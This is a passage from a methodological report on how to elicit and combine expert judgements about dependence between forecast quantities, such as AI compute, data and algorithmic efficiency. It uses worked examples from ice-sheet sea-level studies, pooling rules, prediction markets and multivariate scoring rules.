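The two revisions can't explain the whole rise, because they would bring the average of the seven personal estimates to at most 0.8%. The rest probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They separately averaged the probability of each combination and the risk within it, then multiplied the two averages. This gives a higher figure than averaging everyone's own total if the people who see the most danger in a combination also think it least likely.

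The same form would work for the three AI inputs. A forecaster would judge how likely each of the eight combinations of high and low compute, data and efficiency is, and the chance of a milestone given each one, which takes 15 judgements. But the study measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds. Nobody can check whether those changes would be justified until the first questions resolve in 2030.

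### Conditioning on a common driver

Another approach is to ask experts about something that affects all the inputs. Werner and colleagues describe this approach in their 2017 review as adding auxiliary variables whose uncertainty is easier to quantify. The variables of interest can then depend on one another even if the auxiliary ones are independent.

For AI, the analyst might choose investment, define it exactly (such as total spending on AI chips from 2026 to 2030) and get a distribution for it from people who study it. Each specialist then says how her own input depends on investment. If we measure every quantity in standard deviations from its mean, the answers might be

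compute = 0.7 × investment + u

efficiency = 0.6 × investment + v

where u and v again stand for all other influences. The numbers 0.7 and 0.6 are the loadings, and each equals the correlation between that input and investment. The correlation between compute and efficiency is the average of their product. When we multiply the two equations, the product has four terms. If u and v are independent of investment and of each other, three of these average zero. The remaining term gives

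correlation = 0.7 × 0.6 × Var(investment) = 0.42

because the variance of investment is 1 on this scale. If data has a loading of 0.5, its correlation is 0.35 with compute and 0.30 with efficiency.

With three inputs, this design needs three loadings to give three correlations, so it saves no judgements compared with asking about each pair. With ten inputs, it would need ten loadings instead of 45 correlations. Its main advantage for specialists is that nobody has to judge two unfamiliar inputs at once. An algorithms researcher still has to know how investment affects her field, but not how it affects the supply of chips.

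The design leaves out any direct link between the inputs. If researchers need chips for experiments, u and v, the parts of compute and efficiency that investment does not explain, will be positively correlated. Their standard deviations are √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71, for compute and 0.8 for efficiency. A correlation of 0.3 between u and v therefore adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.17, to the total correlation between compute and efficiency, raising it from 0.42 to 0.59. If training runs and experiments compete for the same chips instead, a correlation of −0.3 between u and v lowers the total to 0.25.

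The analyst can check for such links with one more question: "Suppose you already know how much companies will invest. Would learning that compute is high still change your forecast of efficiency?"

The analyst can add other drivers, such as regulation and chip supply. If the drivers are independent, the analyst multiplies each driver's loadings together and adds up the products. Suppose stricter regulation has a loading of −0.4 on compute and 0.2 on efficiency, because developers with fewer chips work harder to save them. Regulation then contributes −0.08, which lowers the correlation due to the drivers from 0.42 to 0.34. If regulation also discourages investment, the two drivers are dependent and the analyst has to ask about that link too.

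### Probabilistic inversion

Some forecasting models depend on parameters that nobody can observe. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, for example, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute in the long run. Few specialists could give a sensible distribution for either λ or β. In probabilistic inversion, the analyst asks instead about something observable that the model predicts, and works back to the parameters:

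1. Choose a starting distribution for the parameters and draw many sets of values from it.
2. Run the model with each set.
3. Ask the expert for percentiles or probabilities of the observable results.
4. Reweight the sets until the model's results match her answers.

Suppose λ is either 0.35 or 0.7 and β is either 0.5 or 1, with all four pairs equally likely at first. Experimental compute grows by 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) over five years. The expert gives an 80% chance that efficiency will grow by about 2.45 OOMs, a 10% chance of about 1.2, and a 10% chance of 4.9.

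| λ | β | Efficiency growth (OOMs) | Starting weight | Weight after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.45 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1.2 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 25% | 10% |

The two parameters now have a correlation of 0.6, although the expert has never considered either of them. Running the model with the new weights and a distribution for future compute gives a joint distribution of compute and efficiency.

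The first two rows predict the same growth, so the expert's answers can't separate them, and their equal weights come only from the starting distribution. A second question would help, such as how soon efficiency growth would slow after compute growth halved, because the model adjusts faster when β is high. Inversion also assumes that the equations are correct, which is a more serious problem. If the model has no equation for data, no answer about efficiency can show how data is linked to it.

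*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* applies the method to the Antarctic ice sheet. The projections depended considerably on the type of distribution the researchers used to represent the experts' answers, especially in the tails. With a normal distribution, the 90% interval for Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was 0.14 to 0.55 metres. Adding climate records and measurements barely changed that interval but improved the estimates of key parameters. Experts' answers about an output can therefore constrain the forecast while leaving much uncertainty about the parameters behind it.

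The European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used inversion in their joint studies of reactor accidents in the 1990s. Experts estimated measurable quantities, such as how widely a radioactive plume would spread at several distances downwind, and analysts inferred the coefficients of the dispersion models from these estimates. To capture dependence, the studies also asked experts for conditional exceedance probabilities, meaning the probability that one quantity exceeds a given value if another exceeds its own. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens wrote guides to these procedures, which *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* counts among the first guides to eliciting dependence.

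The four designs compare as follows when each input has two levels.

| Design | Main assumption | Judgements | Links it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of conditional questions | People update fully at each step | 7 | None at this level of detail, if the analyst asks about every branch |
| Bayesian network with investment | Missing arrows mean conditional independence | 9 in the example | Any link without an arrow, and loops within one period |
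| Common driver | Inputs are independent once the driver is known | 7 (1 for the driver, 2 for each input) | Direct links between inputs |
| Probabilistic inversion | The model's equations are right | Usually 3 percentiles for each observable result | Anything the model leaves out |

### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied whether people estimate an unknown number better if they split it into factors, estimate each one and multiply the results. In their reanalysis of two earlier studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of the others worse.

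Effective compute in 2030 is both extreme and uncertain, so these results favour splitting it into training compute and algorithmic efficiency. But participants in the experiments gave single numbers, not distributions. The experiments tested whether people's estimates get closer to the true total, and people can estimate a total accurately without understanding how its parts depend on one another.

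Splitting can also fail if the errors in the parts are related. Suppose a forecaster typically misses effective compute by 1 OOM when she estimates it directly, and misses compute and efficiency by 0.6 OOMs each when she estimates them separately. If her two errors are independent, their total is typically 0.85 OOMs, and splitting helps. If they are equally large and always go in the same direction, the total is 1.2 OOMs, and splitting hurts. The superforecasters' errors in the 2022 tournament appear to go in the same direction, since their forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms all now look too slow.

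### The ice-sheet study

One of the fullest practical examples of a decomposition with elicited dependence concerns sea level. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 glaciologists. The experts considered three processes (snow accumulation, discharge of ice into the sea, and meltwater run-off) in each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, which made nine quantities. They gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each quantity for four dates and two paths of global warming, a total of 216 numbers, not counting answers to questions about dependence.

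Setting the warming path in advance is a form of common-driver conditioning. It let the glaciologists judge how ice responds to temperature without also judging how temperature responds to emissions. An earlier study of this kind, in 2013, relied on simple assumptions about how the processes respond to a common cause. Bamber and colleagues instead asked the experts about the dependence that remained at a given level of warming.

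Nine quantities form 36 pairs, but to limit the work, the researchers asked about only 12: the three pairs of processes within each ice sheet and the three pairs of discharges from different ice sheets. For each pair, the experts gave the probability that one quantity exceeds its median if the other does, and the same probability for the 95th percentile. They answered only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and the researchers applied the answers to all the other dates and to the lower warming path.

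Some experts gave probabilities, while others preferred a verbal scale. Kurowicka and colleagues later translated all the answers into seven categories, four of which appear here. The last column shows the answer a normal copula would imply, given the answer about medians.

| Category | Exceeds its median if the other does | Exceeds its 95th percentile if the other does | 95th percentile under a normal copula |
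|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% | about 50% |
| Positive | 70% | 50% | about 30% |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% | about 15% |
| Independent | 50% | 5% | 5% |

An expert could choose different categories for the two questions, and some thought two processes were unrelated in ordinary conditions but linked in extreme ones. A single correlation cannot express this, so the analysts chose a different type of copula for each kind of answer, though they could not always match what the experts had said. One expert's answers implied a 70% chance that if either Greenland's run-off or its discharge was extreme, the other would be too. The network could reach only 47%, because the same expert's answers about other pairs limited the values it could take.

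Kurowicka and colleagues built a Bayesian network for each of the eight experts who had done well enough on 16 seed questions about glaciology. They simulated the total contribution to sea level for each expert, then combined the results. The table gives the figures in millimetres for 2100 with 5 °C of warming.

| Dependence and weighting | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
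| Independent, experts weighted equally | 623 | 2 | 461 | 1,728 |
| Independent, weighted by performance | 589 | 15 | 483 | 1,484 |
| Dependent, weighted by performance | 587 | 0 | 436 | 1,654 |

Including dependence hardly changed the mean but raised the 95th percentile by 11%. (Kurowicka and colleagues also report a 4.8% chance of exceeding 2,000 mm with dependence, which is hard to reconcile with a 95th percentile of 1,654 mm.)

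The effect was somewhat larger over a longer period. Bamber and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* gives a 95th percentile of 966 cm for 2300 with 5 °C of warming, compared with 823 cm if the three ice sheets are independent. Adding up the ice sheets' separate 95th percentiles would give 1,208 cm, which is right only if their contributions are perfectly dependent. The experts' answers therefore put the 95th percentile a little over a third of the way from independence to perfect dependence.

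Other choices mattered as much as dependence. Assuming independence, weighting the experts by performance instead of equally lowered the 95th percentile for 2100 by 14%. The two experts with the most weight (58% combined) disagreed even more, with average forecasts of 789 and 431 mm. Including dependence raised the 95th percentile for seven of the eight experts, but these disagreements partly hid the effect in the combined forecast.

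An AI version would be much smaller. Three inputs form three pairs, so asking the two questions about each pair would take six judgements. In the earlier five-year example, a correlation of 0.5 between compute and efficiency raises the 95th percentile of effective compute growth from 6.6 to 7.0 OOMs, which makes effective compute at that percentile about 2.3 times as large. Dependence in the extremes, of the kind some glaciologists described, could raise the 95th percentile further.

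AI specialists would be at a disadvantage compared with the glaciologists, who all worked on ice sheets and could judge all nine quantities. A chip analyst, for example, would have to answer at least some of the six questions about inputs she doesn't study.

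## Can pooled or interacting experts recover dependence?

Each glaciologist in the ice-sheet study could answer every question about dependence. Someone forecasting AI inputs will more often need to combine partial answers from several specialists. The simplest way is to average the correlations they give. Other designs let specialists skip questions, divide the model between panels, or have people trade or talk with one another.

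### Averaging correlations

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. For example, when business students judged share returns for Clemen and Reilly, averaging their direct answers cut the error across the three pairs of returns from 0.24 to 0.11. Averaging helped least for the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones, because most of the students' errors for that pair went in the same direction.

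*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, which found that adding people helps more than adding question formats, also found diminishing returns to both. The greatest improvement came from averaging only the people who did particularly well individually. A simple formula makes sense of the first two results. If each answer has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of n answers has an error with standard deviation

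σ × √[c + (1 − c)/n]

Suppose each person's error σ is 0.30 and the correlation c between different people's errors is 0.3. Averaging four people reduces the error to 0.21, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.18, but adding more people can't bring it below 0.16. One person's answers to different question formats probably share more of their error. If c is 0.7, averaging four formats only reduces the error to 0.26. Averaging specialists who all repeat the same story about chips and algorithms also helps less, because they share more of their error.

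Morales-Nápoles and colleagues tried giving more weight to people who judge dependence well. They scored each participant in the air-pollution experiment from 0 to 1 for how close that person's complete set of correlations came to the true set. They then left out anyone who scored below a cut-off and averaged the remaining sets, weighting each in proportion to its score. The table compares the results with three alternatives.

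| Dataset and question format | Average person | Equal weights | Performance weights | Best person on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, conditional exceedance | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Real, correlation and ratios | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Altered, conditional exceedance | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Altered, correlation and ratios | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Equal weighting beat the average person every time. Performance weighting did better still, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers used the true correlations to choose the weights and the cut-off, so the result could not be worse than the best individual's.

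The last column is a fairer test because it shows how the person who did best on one dataset did on the other. This person beat the equally weighted average in three of the four cases. The rank correlation between people's scores on the two datasets was about 0.4 in one group of seven and 0.8 in the other. Skill at judging dependence therefore seems to have carried over between the datasets, although skill at judging single quantities hardly predicted skill at judging dependence. Both datasets concerned the same power stations, however, so we don't know whether the skill would carry over to a different subject.

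A weighted average of experts' answers cannot recover a link that none of them reports, because it always lies between the lowest and highest answers. In the earlier common-driver example, the links from investment to compute and to efficiency implied a correlation of 0.42 between compute and efficiency. If a chip analyst and an algorithms researcher each know only their own input's link to investment, both may answer 0 when asked for that correlation. Any weighted average of their answers is then 0, even though their combined knowledge was enough to calculate the 0.42.

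### Pairwise answers that cannot all be true

To stay close to what specialists know, an analyst might take each correlation from whoever knows that pair of inputs best. Three ordinary correlations a, b and c can hold together only if

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

Solving for c shows that it must lie within √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] of ab. If one specialist estimates the correlation between compute and data at 0.8, and another estimates the correlation between compute and algorithmic efficiency at 0.8, the correlation between data and algorithmic efficiency must be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

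Suppose a third specialist sees no link between data and efficiency and answers 0. If we measure each input in standard deviations, the variance of data + efficiency − 1.6 × compute comes out at −0.56. A variance can't be negative, so no joint distribution fits the three answers, and a simulation that needs one will fail.

Analysts can repair such a set in several ways:

| Repair | Compute and data | Compute and efficiency | Data and efficiency |
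|---|---|---|---|
| None (impossible) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Change only the third answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shrink every correlation by the same factor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Find the possible set with the smallest squared changes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

All three repairs stop as soon as the set of correlations becomes possible, and at that point data and efficiency together determine compute exactly. None of the specialists claimed so strong a relationship. The analyst can avoid it by shrinking the correlations further, but can't tell from the specialists' answers how far to go.

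Asking the specialists again is usually better than repairing their answers, because the clash may come from a misunderstanding. The third specialist might have meant that data and efficiency are unrelated for a given amount of compute. In that case she should have given a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and all of the repairs move her answer much too little.

The problem disappears if every expert answers about all three pairs, since the average of several possible sets of correlations is always possible. But specialists then have to answer questions outside their field. Averaging can also lose something on which all the experts agree, as Morales-Nápoles and colleagues note. Suppose two experts both think that data and efficiency are linked only through compute. One gives correlations of 0.9 between compute and data, 0.9 between compute and efficiency, and 0.81 between data and efficiency.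 The other gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41. If data and efficiency were linked only through compute, their averaged correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the averaged set contains a direct link between them that both experts reject.

### Dependence that averaging creates

An analyst can average people's whole joint distributions instead of their correlations. With equal weights for two experts, this amounts to tossing a coin to decide which one to believe. The covariance then has two parts:

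pooled covariance = average of the experts' covariances + covariance of their means

Two experts might each treat compute and efficiency as independent, with a variance of 1 for both. One centres her forecast on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1). The average of their covariances is 0, but their means have a covariance of 1, because the expert who expects more compute also expects more efficiency. Each input has a pooled variance of 2, with 1 from the experts' own uncertainty and 1 from their disagreement, so the pooled correlation is 1/2.

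How the analyst pools forecasts can greatly affect extreme outcomes. In the earlier five-year example, the standard deviations were 0.8 OOMs for compute growth and 0.6 for efficiency growth. An optimist might expect 3.8 OOMs of compute growth and 2.6 of efficiency growth, and a pessimist 2.2 and 1.4. Both treat the inputs as independent.

| Pooling rule | Correlation | Chance of at least 6.5 OOMs |
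|---|---|---|
| Average the joint distributions | 0.5 | 23% |
| Average the forecasts for each input, then assume independence | 0 | 15% |
| Multiply the two joint densities, take the square root and rescale | 0 | 6.7% |

The last rule, geometric pooling, keeps the inputs independent, but its result is as narrow as either expert's own forecast, however far apart the two experts are.

The correlation of 0.5 is informative if the experts disagree about something that affects both inputs. For example, the optimist may expect an investment boom and the pessimist a slump. If compute then turns out one standard deviation above the midpoint between their forecasts, that result was about seven times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the pessimist's. The optimist's weight rises from 50% to 88%, and expected efficiency rises by 0.76 standard deviations. An analyst who did not know how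 much investment there would be should want the pooled forecast to change this way.

The same correlation is misleading if an expert who is right about compute is no more likely to be right about algorithms. The optimist may study chips and have picked up her view of algorithms from a few articles, or she may be optimistic about everything. The two experts may also have meant different things by efficiency, with one counting improvements made after pretraining. The analyst can look for a shared cause by giving both experts the same path of investment and asking again. If their forecasts for both inputs converge, investment explains the disagreement, and the analyst has reason to keep the pooled correlation.

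No pooling rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, lists three reasonable conditions:

- If two events are independent for every expert, they stay independent in the pool.
- Pooling and then updating on new information gives the same result as updating first.
- Pooling and then dropping a variable gives the same result as dropping it first.

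Any rule that meets two of these conditions must copy one of the experts. Averaging joint distributions meets the third condition, so it must break the first, as in the example.

### Experts who skip questions

Ordinary averaging doesn't work when people answer different questions. A chip analyst might give high compute a 50% chance, an algorithms researcher might give high efficiency 30%, and a generalist might give both together 40%. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they are inconsistent because the chance of both can't exceed the 30% chance of high efficiency, which is the upper Fréchet bound here.

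*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, builds on a method by Osherson and Vardi that allows for such gaps. That method replaces the answers with the coherent set that has the smallest sum of squared changes. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, calls this idea minimal mutilation. In the example, the method leaves compute at 50% and moves the other two answers to 35%.

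These repaired forecasts never have a worse total Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. This is because any outcome is itself a coherent set of zeros and ones, and moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every coherent set. Individual answers can still score worse, and the dependence can still be implausible. With both answers at 35%, efficiency can be high only when compute is high, which none of the three people claimed.

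Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts. MBA students had forecast share prices and economic indicators, basketball fans had forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners had forecast local property and pollution. The groups had 17 to 47 members, and each person judged 34 events, 24 of which were combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

| Forecasts | Average Brier score over the five sets (lower is better) |
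|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.267 |
| Each person's answers made coherent | 0.232 |
| Simple average for each event | 0.225 |
| Everyone's answers made coherent together | 0.209 |

The method beat simple averaging on all five sets, though averaging alone brought most of the improvement. The original answers were poor. Someone who gave each single event a 50% chance and treated the events as independent would expect to score about 0.21 if half of the single events came true. The results therefore show that the method improves poor judgements, but they are weak evidence that the forecasters knew how the events were related.

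The test also differs from the AI case because its answers were missing by chance, as the researchers assigned events at random. AI specialists would skip the questions they found hardest, which are likely to be the ones about links. If the generalist in the example had also abstained, the method would have left compute at 50% and efficiency at 30%, and the chance of both could have been anything from 0 to 30%.

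Predd and colleagues extended the approach to panels whose members choose what to assess in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* covers judges who differ in credibility. For example, if the analyst gives the algorithms researcher's 30% three times the weight of the generalist's 40%, the combined estimate is 32.5%, rather than the 35% that equal weights would give.

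### Separate panels for separate inputs

According to Hanson, people who build large probability models usually avoid pooling by choosing one expert for each variable. A more formal version gives each part of the model to a panel. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) argues that one comprehensive probability model is usually inappropriate for a large system that spans several fields. In its example, a nuclear emergency, different experts supply different models in a network.

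Panels can work separately only if they first agree on a few things. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes the main conditions. Everyone has to accept a set of irrelevance statements, such as "once we know compute and investment, learning about data wouldn't change our estimate of efficiency". Each panel has to accept what the other panels conclude about their own subjects. If the model supports a decision, everyone also has to agree on the general form of the function used to value the outcomes.

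For AI, a compute panel might forecast growth of 3 OOMs over five years, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The algorithms panel would then supply an equation:

efficiency growth = 1.1 + s × compute growth + other influences

Here s is the response of efficiency to compute. Suppose the panel gives s a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and other influences bring the standard deviation of efficiency growth to 0.6. If the two panels' uncertainties are independent, the covariance between compute and efficiency is the mean of s times the variance of compute growth, or 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.8 and 0.6, gives a correlation of 0.40, which neither panel had to estimate.

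*Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017), which extends work by Leonelli and Smith, shows that panels often need to pass on only a few summaries, such as means and variances. This keeps even a huge system fast enough to use during an emergency. But means and variances are enough only if the value of a decision depends on nothing else. The chance that AI reaches a milestone very early depends on the shape of the distribution's tails, so the panels would have to pass on more than means and variances.

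The result also depends on the panels' uncertainties being independent. If investors' reactions to research give s and compute growth a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between compute and efficiency rises from 0.40 to 0.59. The combined forecast would then be wrong even if each panel had judged its own quantity perfectly, because neither panel was responsible for the link between s and compute growth.

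The panels could also find it hard to agree on the irrelevance statements. A researcher who believes that most algorithmic progress is really better data would reject the one above. The panels would have to settle that dispute before they started, and the mathematics guarantees only that the combined forecast is coherent.

### Markets in combinations of outcomes

A combinatorial prediction market lets people bet on combinations of outcomes and on conditional probabilities, as well as on single events. Ordinary markets need several traders for each bet, so they fail if only one person knows anything about a question. Hanson's design solves this with an automated market maker that holds a complete joint distribution. Anyone may change any part of it, and receives

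b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative result is a loss.

Suppose the market starts with 25% on each combination of high or low compute and high or low efficiency. An algorithms researcher believes that efficiency has a 70% chance of being high if compute is high. She can bet on this link without taking a position on compute by raising the probability that both are high to 35% and lowering the probability of high compute with low efficiency to 15%. She gains 0.34b if both turn out high, loses 0.51b if only compute does, and neither gains nor loses if compute is low.

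A chip analyst can raise the probability of high compute from 50% to 70% without changing another expert's conditional probability of high efficiency given compute. The probability of high efficiency then rises from 60% to 64%, even if the analyst knows nothing about algorithms. If all eight combinations started out equally likely, a market for three inputs with two levels each would cost its sponsor at most about 2.1b on average, where b is the market's liquidity parameter. Three separate markets would cost the same in total.

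Hanson and two colleagues tested combinatorial markets in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009). They gave people different pieces of information about yes-or-no variables, only some of which were correlated. One version had three people and three variables, and the other had six people and eight variables, with 256 possible combinations. The experiment compared simple markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, and individuals who reported their beliefs alone. The researchers combined the individual reports in two ways. Hanson later wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments had confirmed that the approach is feasible and accurate. He invented the design, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

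The method has also worked on a large scale outside the laboratory. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues, describes a market where users could construct and bet on any of millions of predictions about the 2012 presidential, Senate and governors' races. Their bets produced detailed estimates of the joint distribution and of conditional probabilities. Elections suit this method because dozens of related races finish on the same night. A bet on compute and efficiency in 2030 would tie up a trader's money for years and settle on a single outcome.

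Markets in general have a mixed record. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites a comparison across 261 economic and policy forecasts in which prediction markets were more accurate than the average answer in polls of forecasters. It also cites several laboratory experiments in which traders with different private information substantially mispriced an asset. AI specialists would be in much the same position as those traders, because each knows things the others don't.

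Rewards are also smallest where dependence may matter most. The algorithms researcher above can expect to earn about 0.041b if her beliefs are correct. Someone who correctly raises the chance of very fast growth in both inputs from 1% to 3% can expect only 0.013b, although that change could affect a forecast of early arrival much more than hers would.

### Discussion between specialists

In a facilitated discussion, specialists can use one another's knowledge before they answer. For example, when asked the earlier question about compute growing half as fast as expected, an algorithms researcher who imagines an export ban expects to lose 0.40 OOMs of efficiency for each OOM of compute lost. Using the earlier probabilities, her expected loss would rise to 0.56 OOMs if a chip specialist convinced her that weak demand was the most likely reason, or fall to 0.22 if the most likely reason was a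 voluntary pause.

Experts need to exchange reasons as well as numbers to recover dependence. In theory, rational people who start with the same beliefs and keep hearing each other's estimates will end up agreeing. But as Hanson points out, many different sets of information can lead to the same probability. If the chip specialist says only that compute has a 30% chance of growing slowly, the algorithms researcher can't tell whether to expect a ban or a pause.

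A facilitator also has to turn the conversation into numbers. Nobody did this for the arguments that teams wrote down in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The ice-sheet researchers asked for numbers at their workshops, and the experts still disagreed widely. Neither exercise compared people's judgements of dependence before and after discussion, so we can't tell whether discussion made those judgements more accurate.

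Discussion can make the average worse if it leads people to share their mistakes. In the earlier example with four people, each person's error was 0.30, and averaging reduced it to 0.21. If discussion raised the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.8, each person's error would have to fall to about 0.22 to keep the average as accurate as before. To see whether that has happened, the facilitator can collect everyone's answers privately before and after the discussion. If the answers moved closer together but nobody can name a new fact that changed their mind, the first set is probably the better one to average.

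## How could an elicited dependence be tested?

There will be only one pair of values for compute and algorithmic efficiency in 2030, which is not enough to test a forecaster's stated correlation between them. A test needs many pairs and a score that is sensitive to errors about dependence.

### Why one outcome says so little

Suppose a forecaster puts the correlation r between compute and efficiency at 0.59, and so gives a 70% chance that both will fall on the same side of their medians. A second forecaster, who thinks they are independent, gives 50%. If they do fall on the same side, someone who had found the two forecasters equally credible should now give only a 58% probability that the first is right.

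The exact values are more informative. If both inputs are one standard deviation above their medians, the evidence favours an r of 0.59 over independence by 1.8 to 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the evidence favours independence by 3.4 to 1. Even if the first forecaster is exactly right, it takes about 14 independent outcomes on average, or 70 years at one outcome every five years, before the evidence favours her forecast by 20 to 1.

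Another problem is that an analyst can score a conditional question only if its condition occurs. If a forecaster says how fast efficiency will grow when compute is above its 90th percentile, then by her own forecast there is a 90% chance that nobody will be able to score her answer. Asking her for one answer if compute is above its median and another if it is below guarantees that an analyst can score one of them. This doesn't work for a question about an export ban, because years without a ban don't test what she said about a ban.

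### How many pairs a test needs

If an analyst calculates a correlation r from n independent pairs, its standard error is approximately

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

With 12 pairs and an r of 0.5, the standard error is 0.75/√11, or about 0.23. That is as large as the typical error students made when they judged correlations between share returns, so 12 pairs are too few to tell whether an AI forecaster did better or worse than the students. The standard error falls to 0.14 with 30 pairs and 0.08 with 100.

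An analyst needs about 29 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.25 takes about 94 pairs.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is unlikely if they share a cause such as an investment boom. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied the same problem for single quantities. The Classical Model is Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the questions can't provide more information than about 15 independent ones in Cooke's usual format,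 however many are used.

### Scores for joint forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that scores for one quantity at a time can't detect errors about dependence, because they use only the marginal distributions.

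The energy score handles several quantities together:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the observed set of values, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two points. Lower scores are better. The energy score is strictly proper, but *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) cites several critics who found that it changes little when the forecast dependence is wrong.

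The energy score penalises errors in dependence only weakly. Suppose the true correlation r is 0.59 and two forecasters both know the marginal distributions exactly, with each input measured in standard deviations. The forecaster who also knows r gets an average energy score of 0.865, and the one who assumes independence gets 0.876. Misplacing one median by about a fifth of a standard deviation would worsen the score by as much.

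The variogram score focuses on dependence by comparing the observed gap between two quantities with the gap the forecast implied. Its drawback is that it is proper but not strictly proper, according to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022). For example, a forecast that puts every quantity too high by the same amount still gets all the gaps right.

In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues tested how well such scores work with few outcomes. They built forecasts with 19 kinds of known error, each just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. The logarithmic score depends on the probability density the forecast gave to what happened. When the forecast wrongly left out positive correlations between all the variables,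 the energy and variogram scores detected the error only about a quarter of the time, and would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score.

Larger errors were easier to detect. In a test based on solar-power data, the energy and variogram scores always detected the error when the researchers had removed every correlation. These experiments involved many more variables than the three AI inputs, so the detection rates may not apply here.

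Marcotte and colleagues studied alternatives to the logarithmic score partly because many forecasting models can't calculate a probability density. An analyst who joins three marginal distributions with a normal copula has no such difficulty. If everyone in the test also uses the same marginal distributions, only the copula affects their relative scores. For two inputs, the gain over assuming independence is

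gain = −½ ln(1 − r²) + [2rxy − r²(x² + y²)] / [2(1 − r²)]

where r is the forecaster's answer, and x and y are the outcomes, measured in standard deviations after transforming each input to a normal distribution. With an r of 0.59 and both outcomes at 1, the gain is 0.585. Raising e to that power gives the odds of 1.8 to 1 above. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) also separates the two parts of a forecast, with scores that evaluate the marginals and the copula individually.

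### The dependence calibration score

Morales-Nápoles and a colleague proposed a score in 2013 that compares an expert's correlations directly with the correct ones. In their 2017 review, Werner and colleagues called it the only calibration score for multivariate judgements that they knew of. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. With a normal copula, the score is

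D = 1 − √(1 − η)

η = [det(C) × det(E)]^(1/4) / √det[(C + E)/2]

C is the correct correlation matrix (the table of all pairwise correlations), and E is the expert's. The determinant, det, is 1 if the quantities are independent and 0 if some of them completely determine another. For two quantities with correlation r, it is 1 − r².

A perfect answer scores 1, but a useless one can score far above 0. If the true correlation is 0.5, the formula gives these scores:

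| Expert's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |

Someone who always answered "no correlation" would score 0.80 here, so an expert's score means little until the analyst compares it with that baseline. The score also penalises overstatement more than understatement, and an answer of 0.9 scores as badly as one with the wrong sign.

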